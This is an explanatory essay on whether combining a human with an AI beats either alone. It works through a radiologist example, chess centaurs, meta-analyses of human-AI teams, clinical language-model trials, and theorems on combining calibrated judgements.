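# Whether combining humans with AI yields the strengths of both: information, timing and decision rights

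## The idea that a human and an AI together get the best of both

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system work on the same decision. For example, a radiologist reads a chest scan while a program shows beside the image whether it found a nodule, and the radiologist then signs the report. A hospital can also let the program clear the easy scans and send her only the rest, or have it draft every report for her to check. In each case, people usually expect that the two together should have the strengths of both, because she has years of training and knows the patient, and the program does not tire.

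To find out whether they do, the hospital needs three results on the same scans: how often the radiologist is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the two are right together. Take a made-up set of 100 scans, on which she would get 80 right by herself and the AI would get 85 right by itself. Their answers might line up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 70 | 10 |
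| **Radiologist wrong** | 15 | 5 |

If she gets 83 right when she can see the AI's finding, the AI has helped her. This is augmentation, which means the human with AI does better than the human alone. But the hospital would have got 85 right by using the AI alone. Complementarity is stricter and requires the human with AI to do better than either alone, which here means getting at least 86 right.

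Some researchers say "synergy" instead of "complementarity". *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research, writes the two results as differences in performance (P) between the human and AI together (H+A) and the human (H) or AI (A) alone. Augmentation means that P(H+A) − P(H) is above zero, and synergy means that P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)} is above zero, where "max" means the larger of the two values. For the radiologist with 83 right answers, the differences are +3 and −2.

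The outcome depends on the 25 scans where she and the AI disagree. She is right on ten of them, and if she drops her finding to follow the AI, that is over-reliance. The AI is right on the other fifteen, and if she keeps her own finding, that is under-reliance. An override is any decision she makes that departs from the AI's recommendation, whether the decision is right or wrong.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a pair doesn't always have to choose between its two initial answers. A clinician and a program that exchange information may arrive at a diagnosis that neither first proposed, and they may average their estimates when the answer is a number. A yes-or-no finding allows no third answer, so the radiologist can only choose between the two.

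### Where the hope came from

The belief that people and machines have complementary strengths is older than AI advice. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people or machines do better. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* quotes him as having surveyed "the kinds of things men can do better than present-day machines ...". According to the report, computers were faster and more accurate at deduction, but nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively, from examples to a general rule.

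Read literally, the Fitts list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. They were right to, because a program that reads scans today has usually learned to do so from examples. Half a century later, Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can sort in advance.

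The best-known statement of this hope is J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. In 1957 he had tried to record how he spent his own working hours. He estimated that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that one person is a poor sample, but his estimate helps explain why he expected so much from a machine that could take over that work.

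Licklider's claim was more modest than the modern slogan. He expected the partnership to do intellectual work much more effectively than "man alone", which is augmentation. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate such work in the distant future, and he expected the symbiosis to come before then, in a period he thought might last 10 years or 500.

Both schemes also divide the work by kind of task, but the radiologist and her program answer the same question. That question involves diagnosis and pattern-matching, areas where Licklider expected the computer to have a "clearly secondary status". A list of what people and computers are generally good at gives her little help when she and the program disagree about a particular scan.

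### Chess with engines

A 1998 chess match that seemed to prove complementarity could not test it, because neither side was a computer playing alone. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer a year earlier, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a PC running a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before the match. With engines they drew 3–3, because the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

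In 2005, the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, teams of human and machine dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who had engines of their own. Kasparov put their win down to process, saying they were good at steering their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

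Eight such tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-machine teams, which players call centaurs, consistently won them, although engines were already stronger than any human. One of the winning entries was Hydra's, so the teams' record may not have been quite so consistent. Humans and engines therefore did complement each other in chess, at least for some years.

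In chess, the advantage of pairing a human with an engine is much harder to find now. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle event called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur, a human-engine team, came third. Correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to consult engines, now produces mostly draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with a score of +2 (two more wins than losses), with one win coming from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with +12. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win, and blames the spread of powerful engines and databases that almost everyone can afford.

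These draws do not prove that people add nothing, since every player has engines and nobody is playing against an engine alone. In *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a former highly ranked player argues that people still help by finding mistakes in opening books and by comparing several engines whose weaknesses they know. Testing this would require a match between a strong team and the same engines running on the same hardware without human help. There seems to be no recent published match of that kind. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, also describe direct measurement of complementarity as a largely open area.

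Humans probably did have an edge over engines around 2005, but in choosing moves that edge is probably now small or absent. Ciancarini and Pareschi think some of it has moved to selecting, configuring and tuning the engines. They cite tournament evidence that ordinary chess skill predicts results less well once strong engines take part.

### Why the strengths do not pass to the pair by themselves

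This hope is incomplete because the radiologist cannot see the table of 100 scans. When she and the AI disagree, she has to decide whose finding to use without knowing the truth. The pair therefore benefits from each one's strengths only on the scans where she recognises who is right.

Suppose that she cannot tell at all and tosses a coin at every disagreement. On average she gets half of the 25 right. Together with the 70 scans that both would get right anyway, this makes 82.5, exactly halfway between her 80 and the AI's 85. The same holds for any two accuracies. If someone picks the human's answer with a fixed chance p, whatever the case looks like, the expected accuracy is

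p × (human accuracy) + (1 − p) × (AI accuracy).

With p at one half this is the plain mean of the two accuracies, and with any other p it is a weighted mean. A mean can never be larger than the larger of the numbers that go into it, so choosing at random never beats the better single source. (Averaging two numerical estimates is a different operation and can beat both: if the true value is 10 and the guesses are 8 and 12, their average is exactly right.)

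However, the coin does beat the radiologist, by 82.5 to 80, so augmentation can occur without any skill in combining answers. When people do better with an AI than without it, this may be only because the AI was better than they were and they sometimes followed it.

Beating the AI is harder. If she leaves the agreed answers alone, her score with the AI is 85, plus the number of wrong AI answers she overrides, minus the number of right ones she overrides. Her good overrides have to outnumber her bad ones, so she must choose correctly on at least 16 of the 25 disagreements. Choosing correctly on all 25 would give her a score of 95. She has to choose more accurately as the AI improves. Suppose the AI alone gets 95 scans right while she still gets 80, with 2 scans that only she gets right and 17 that only the AI gets right. She now has to choose correctly on at least 18 of the 19 disagreements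 to beat the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a human in this position an "asymmetric error channel", someone who has few chances to improve on the AI's choice and many chances to make it worse.

The arithmetic seems to carry over to chess, even though each move depends on the ones before and random switching between two players could break up the plans of both. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this with simulated teams. They paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and set the pair against a third program, Stockfish, for 1,000 games. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as one half, Maia alone averaged 0.3995, Leela alone averaged 0.3515, and a team that chose between their moves at random scored between the two.

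Next they had a strong chess engine choose between the partners' moves when they disagreed, and the team's score rose to 0.4775, well above Maia alone. Letting the engine search more deeply helped surprisingly little. At its deepest setting it would have averaged 0.942 playing its own moves, but the team never got past 0.501. Knowing when to use each partner seems to have mattered more here than skill at chess, because the team reached 0.5435 with a network that had learned from game results which partner to use in which position and never saw the proposed moves.

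That advantage disappeared when the partners were unequal in strength. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the chess engine was the better selector, and with a much stronger Leela, neither selector improved on Leela alone. No people took part, so the experiment provides evidence about how hard selecting is but little about how well people do it.

In experiments, people working with AI have sometimes done better than either alone and sometimes not. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each from the work of Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, whose 2024 meta-analysis found that the average pair did worse than the better of its two members. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Choosing at random between their answers would have given 64%, so the people had some idea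 of when to follow the AI, but not enough to match its accuracy. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

Malone suggests that a person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This explanation fits both examples, but it was made after the fact. Being good at a task is also a different skill from judging someone else's answer to it. In the chess simulation, the selector was far stronger than either of its partners but still missed most of the possible gain.

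A designer can change the conditions under which people try to recognise the right answer, but cannot make them recognise it by instruction alone. Information is what each side knows about the case and what it shows the other. Timing covers who judges first, and how long the person has before and after seeing the AI's answer. A decision right is the authority to settle a case, veto an answer or choose which cases go to whom. Responsibility means that a particular person must answer for the result, which is only reasonable if that person had the time, knowledge and authority to change it.

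## Choosing what the combination has to beat

Before the hospital changes what the radiologist sees or who decides, it has to define success. It can compare the pair with the human alone or with the better single source, meaning the human or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. In the made-up example, the radiologist gets 83 answers right with the AI, which is more than the radiologist alone (80) but fewer than the AI alone (85).

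The human alone is the right baseline when the AI is not allowed to decide by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives legal, ethical and safety reasons why full automation may be impossible. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) adds that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be accountable for a decision, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. If a radiologist must sign every report, the hospital is choosing between a radiologist with the AI and one without it.

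If the hospital is allowed to use the AI alone, the pair should have to beat whichever is more accurate alone, the radiologist or the AI. A pair that scores 83 takes up a radiologist's time and makes two more errors than the AI would alone. The AI's own score is worth measuring even where the law forbids automation, because it shows how much accuracy the pair is losing.

Both baselines also have to be realistic. "Human alone" should mean the person who would otherwise do the work, with their usual books and search engines. "AI alone" should mean the AI with the information it would get in practice. If a nurse has to examine the patient and write up the symptoms first, the AI is not really working alone.

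### Counting costs as well as errors

Accuracy counts all errors equally. A reviewer of the Vaccaro paper objected to this in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that people stay involved in radiology and bail decisions because "we are worried about tail performance", meaning rare errors in unusual cases, which an average does not capture. Vaccaro and her co-authors agreed that the point was important and suggested measures that weight each kind of error by how severe its consequences are expected to be.

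Weighing errors in this way can reverse the result. Suppose that the AI's 15 errors are 5 missed nodules and 10 false alarms, while the pair's 17 errors are 2 missed nodules and 15 false alarms. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed nodule does 20, the AI's errors do 5 × 20 + 10 = 110 units of harm and the pair's do 2 × 20 + 15 = 55. The pair is less accurate but does half the harm. It avoids 55 units of harm over 100 scans, so adding the radiologist is worthwhile only if her time is worth less than 0.55 units per scan.

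This argument needs evidence that people catch the rare, serious errors, and the reviewer gave none. Such evidence is hard to get. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with more than 9,000 patients in Kenya. It reports that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would have required more than 100,000 patients.

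### The 2024 meta-analysis

The main evidence on both baselines is a meta-analysis, which pools results from many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74. These reported 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

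The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality. To compare them, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

g = (average with AI − average of the baseline) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

N is the total number of participants, and the last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For example, suppose 20 people working with an AI average 70%, a comparison group of 20 averages 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The difference is −0.5 standard deviations, the correction is about 0.98, and g is −0.49. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

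On average, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The combinations performed better than the human alone (g = +0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). The average pair therefore achieved augmentation, which means beating the human alone, but not complementarity, which means beating both the human and the AI.

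The negative result is fairly robust. The estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one effect size, experiment or paper was left out. The estimated gain over the human alone may be too high, because gains tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Vaccaro and her co-authors found no such pattern in the comparison with the better single source.

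The average also covers very different results:

| Experiments | g against the better single source | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, which supplied about 85% of the effect sizes, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes and is not distinguishable from zero, so it does not establish complementarity. But the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that creating something often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in around a person's idea. In most of the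 decision tasks, the human and the AI both answered the whole question.

Pairs did not do significantly better or worse when the AI explained its answer or when it displayed its confidence, although both features had received a lot of research.

### Does the better judge also know whom to trust?

The widest gap in the table is between experiments where the human was better than the AI and experiments where the AI was better. The authors explain it as Malone did for the hotel reviews and bird images, by saying that the better judge also knows better when to trust the AI. Both examples come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which tested 225 people on three tasks. These two tasks are unusually easy to compare because they used the same interface and the AI was right 73% of the time in both.

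With the hotel reviews, people could have beaten a coin toss between their own answer and the AI's without being able to tell good advice from bad. Someone who was right 55% of the time alone and followed the AI on a randomly chosen 78% of the reviews would also have averaged 69%. With the birds, randomly mixing answers that were 73% and 81% accurate could not have averaged more than 81%. People reached 90%, so the AI must have helped them on the images where they needed it.

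These results fit the authors' explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If people mostly keep their own answers, the pair will score close to the human alone, which is enough to beat a weaker AI but usually not a stronger one.

People seem to keep their own answers when an AI disagrees with them. Berger and Analytis's team analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

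Suppose the radiologist behaves this way. On the original 100 scans, both sides are right on 70, only she is right on 10 and only the AI is right on 15. With the AI's advice, she would score 70 + 0.80 × 10 + 0.34 × 15 = 83.1, which is better than her 80 alone but worse than the AI's 85. If instead only she were right on 15 scans and only the AI on 10, she would score 70 + 0.80 × 15 + 0.34 × 10 = 85.4, which beats both her own 85 and the AI's 80. Her skill at judging advice is the same in both cases, but the pair achieves complementarity only in the second, where she is more accurate than the AI.

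Direct evidence for the authors' explanation is mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that people who lack expertise tend to rely too much on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex. In the ten-dataset study, people who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with advice, but this would also happen if they mostly kept their own answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a counter-example. Its 110 participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 66% of the time. With the AI's help, people reached 67% when its stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, and 78% when its confidence was a very good guide. Each condition had only 21 to 23 participants, but the result suggests that people can use help from a more accurate AI to outperform it if they have a usable sign of when it is right.

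According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), complementarity depends on the ability to detect and correct the AI's errors, which depends partly on how well a person's confidence tracks their accuracy. The radiologist who reads scans best may therefore not be the best judge of when the program is wrong. A hospital could find out by counting how often each radiologist is right and wrong to override it.

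### Why the average may not apply

The −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone put the heterogeneity at 97.7%, which means almost all the variation between results came from real differences between studies and comparisons rather than from chance in who took part. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Some experiments estimated accuracy from 15 images and others from 500, and the weighting did not account for this.

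The AI systems also predate current models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer combinations may have been better, but a real loss is also harder to detect with fewer studies.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies gave such feedback, and without it people have little chance to learn when to override the AI.

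When people got feedback, the combination's average g against the better of the human or the AI alone was +0.12, compared with −0.17 when they did not, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a g of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can check them against the outcome.

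This is a reasonable criticism, but the evidence for it is still weak. The result for explanations with feedback came from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval ran from −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. It is also unclear how often real workplaces give good feedback. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and on many scans will never find out.

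### Whether language models have changed the pattern

The pattern has mostly held. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

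Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. The other 91% therefore cannot show whether the human improved on the AI or held it back. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest.

The new meta-analysis has a finding that counts against the idea that better judges make better use of AI. Pairs beat the human alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the human was. In the earlier meta-analysis, pairs clearly beat the human when the human was stronger. In the new one, experiments in which the human and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks, had better results against both baselines. The earlier one had only three experiments with sub-tasks assigned in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The researchers warn that these comparisons are exploratory and do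 not establish causes.

*AutoAnalysis* is also not an independent check, because the same three people designed both studies. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent agreed with 83% of a sample of inclusion decisions and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers.

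Trials with doctors show small gains at best. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources. Physicians with the model spent 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

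Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies to pool. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by about 5 percentage points in the two studies that measured them, but the likely effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They found no overall time saving, and people working with the AI did not consistently beat the AI alone. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the model's standard output did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy.

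Less experienced people gain more from using a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found an improvement among less experienced physicians but none among specialists. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, non-specialists' decisions improved from 60% correct to 85%, while the gain for expert specialists was not significant. These are gains over the human alone, and they may be large mainly because less experienced people had more to gain from following the model. A hospital that tested a model on students could overestimate how much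 it would help specialists.

In the Kenyan trial, the human alone was the right baseline because patients were already seeing clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, and nobody was proposing to replace the officers with the software. Agweyu and Mwaniki's team randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model built into the medical record. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

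The model improved the officers' notes, and reviewers more often rated the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. It cost about US$0.04 per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile at that price, but the trial was too small to establish one.

The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

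Members of the public did even worse with chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was less often than the control group. Chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

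Much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations. When they didn't, it was often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. However, a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the loss, since the models usually named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario.

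The 94.9% is also an unrealistic baseline for someone who is ill at home, because doctors wrote the scenarios behind it and nobody will write one for that person. The fairer baseline is what people would do without a chatbot, and people using the chatbots didn't beat that easier baseline either.

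## Checking whether the human and the AI make different mistakes

When a human and an AI give separate answers and the pair chooses between them, the pair can beat its better member only if each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. The hospital can check this before it designs a screen or decides who makes the final decision. It needs a set of past scans with reliable answers, and the radiologist and the AI must judge every scan separately. If she sees the AI's finding first, her answers may partly copy it, and the check will miss AI errors she would have caught on her own.

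The results go into a four-cell table. In the made-up example of 100 scans, both the radiologist and the AI were right on 70, only the AI on 15, only the radiologist on 10 and neither on 5. The opportunity is the share of cases that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong, which is 10% here. Adding it to the AI's accuracy of 85% gives the oracle ceiling of 95%, the accuracy of an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever the human or the AI has one.

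Such a selector could beat the better single source by at most the number of cases in the smaller of the two cells where only one side is right. For the radiologist and the AI, that is 10 scans in 100.

The hospital cannot work this out from the two accuracy figures alone. Suppose she gets 80 of 100 scans right and the AI gets 85. If the AI is right on all 80 of hers, the opportunity is zero and the ceiling is 85. If they never fail on the same scan, she is right on all 15 that the AI gets wrong, so the opportunity is 15 and the ceiling is 100.

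### A check on 3,957 questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran this check on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Most of the questions resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. People had to judge, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The main AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Per 1,000 questions, the results were:

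| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans right** | 498 | 127 |
| **Humans wrong** | 155 | 220 |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the questions and the humans on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7%, so the oracle ceiling was 78.0%.

On 282 of every 1,000 questions, either the human or the AI was right but not both, and on 55% of those it was the AI. A method for choosing between their answers therefore has to choose correctly on more than 55% of these questions to beat the AI alone. Choosing correctly on 70% would bring overall accuracy to about 69.5%, a third of the way from the AI's accuracy to that of always choosing correctly. The automatic selection rules the researchers tried did not, on average, beat the better of the two alone.

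The humans and the AI were also often wrong on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions (37.5% of 34.7%), but both were wrong on 22%. With independent errors and the same accuracies, the opportunity would have been 21.7% and the ceiling 87%.

These figures are for committees of three raters. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, committees were right 71.0% of the time and individual raters 60.2%, so a hospital that plans to have one radiologist per scan should fill in its table with single readings. The raters were also not specialists, so the 12.7% is a poor estimate of what a radiologist would add.

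### Replacing the human with a second AI

If the aim is to catch the first AI's errors, a second AI might do it more cheaply than a person. To compare the two options, Shi and colleagues used φ (phi), a measure of how closely two sets of right and wrong answers match. It is 1 when both sides fail on exactly the same cases and 0 when their errors are unrelated:

φ = (both right × both wrong − only AI right × only human right) ÷ √(AI right × AI wrong × human right × human wrong)

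The shares in the table above give a φ of about 0.39. On the 3,163 questions held out for testing, φ was 0.41 for humans and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet alone answered 67.0% of these questions correctly. The ceiling was 74.9% for Sonnet paired with Gemini and 79.1% for Sonnet paired with the humans. So out of every 100 answers from Sonnet, the humans could have corrected about 12 and Gemini about 8.

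This comparison is fair because the humans and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 64.6% and 64.9%. A low correlation means little without similar accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip has a φ of zero with any AI. Pairing a coin with an AI that is right 65.3% of the time would give a ceiling of about 83%, which is higher than the ceiling with the real humans. But nobody could use the coin to find the AI's errors.

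Other research also suggests that language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

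Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but chance alone can produce a ceiling that high. If 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions, on average.

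In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image classifiers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. A statistical model combined the answers of two humans, two machines, or one of each. It also estimated the correlation between the partners' underlying confidence, which is a different measure from φ. This correlation was about 0.4 for a human and a machine, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

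As a result, adding a machine to a human sometimes raised accuracy more than adding a second human, even when the machine was less accurate than the second human. This happened only when the human and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. Adding AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always help more than adding a second person. The classifiers are old. Software trained on images with known answers combined the human and machine answers, so the experiment does not show that a person could have combined them equally well.

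A partner's value therefore depends on what it adds to the other side. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define an AI's value to a human as the reduction in expected loss from making the best use of both sides' information rather than the human's alone. They prove that this value can be any multiple, including zero, of the AI's value by itself.

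Their definition also shows that the oracle ceiling applies only to choosing between two finished answers. Suppose a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is enough alone to justify treatment. Both would answer "don't treat", and if the patient has the disease, the case falls in the "both wrong" cell. But the combined evidence might be enough, so a pair that shares evidence can sometimes get such a case right.

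### Why accuracy and confidence do not settle the matter

Letting the more confident side decide each scan, without the joint table, is not safe in general, even if both sides judge their own uncertainty perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for every rule of this kind in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each side gives a probability. Both sides are calibrated, which means, for example, that of all the scans to which the AI gives a 75% chance of a nodule, exactly 75% have one. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into an answer. Peng and his co-authors call a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the *less* accurate side, whatever the set of cases. That is a much lower bar than complementarity. Even so, they prove that every reliable strategy always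 follows the same side, except possibly when the other side is completely certain. (It may also give a fixed answer when the side it follows is at exactly 50%.)

A small example, built with the method in their proof, shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose the radiologist and the AI judge these 18 scans:

| Scans | Nodule? | Radiologist's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% |
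| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | No | 33% | 75% |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. The radiologist gives a 75% probability of a nodule on eight scans, six of which have one, and a one-third probability on three scans, one of which does. She is always right when she is certain. The same is true of the AI. If each answers "nodule" whenever the probability is above one half, each gets 15 of the 18 scans right.

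One rule is to let the more confident side decide, meaning the one whose probability is further from one half. On the first two scans, the radiologist's 75% outweighs the AI's 33%, and the answer is wrong. The same happens on the two scans in the fourth row, with the roles reversed. The rule gets only 14 scans right, fewer than either side alone. Averaging the two probabilities does no better, because 75% and 33% average to 54%, which again gives "nodule".

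The rule fails because the radiologist's 75% is correct only as an average over all eight scans where she gives that figure. The AI gives 33% for two of those scans, and neither has a nodule. Somebody who had recorded both probabilities and the true answer for each scan would know this, and would get all 18 right by answering "no nodule" whenever the radiologist gives 75% and the AI gives 33%. But on another set of scans the same combination might always mean a nodule, and the new rule would then be wrong every time it applied.

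According to Peng and colleagues, methods that combine judgements successfully rely either on independent judgements or on data about how the judges' answers vary with each other and with the truth. Nobody can guarantee that a human's and an AI's judgements are independent, so the hospital needs the data. The four-cell table provides some of it, but shows only how often each side is right when the other is wrong. For a usable rule, the hospital also needs some sign of which side is right before the truth is known.

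The theorem shows that every rule that really uses both sides will fail on some possible set of cases, but not that such rules usually fail. On the most distorted images in the photograph experiment, a combination that used both sides' confidence and a record of their typical errors was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for one that used neither. The theorem also counts all errors equally and covers only yes-or-no answers. If the goal is an accurate probability, measured by squared error, the simple average is never worse than the less accurate side.

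The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one side decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The guarantee holds only if the overriding side is certain and calibrated. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the probability may no longer be 95% once the other side's answer is known.

### Relative skill has to vary from case to case

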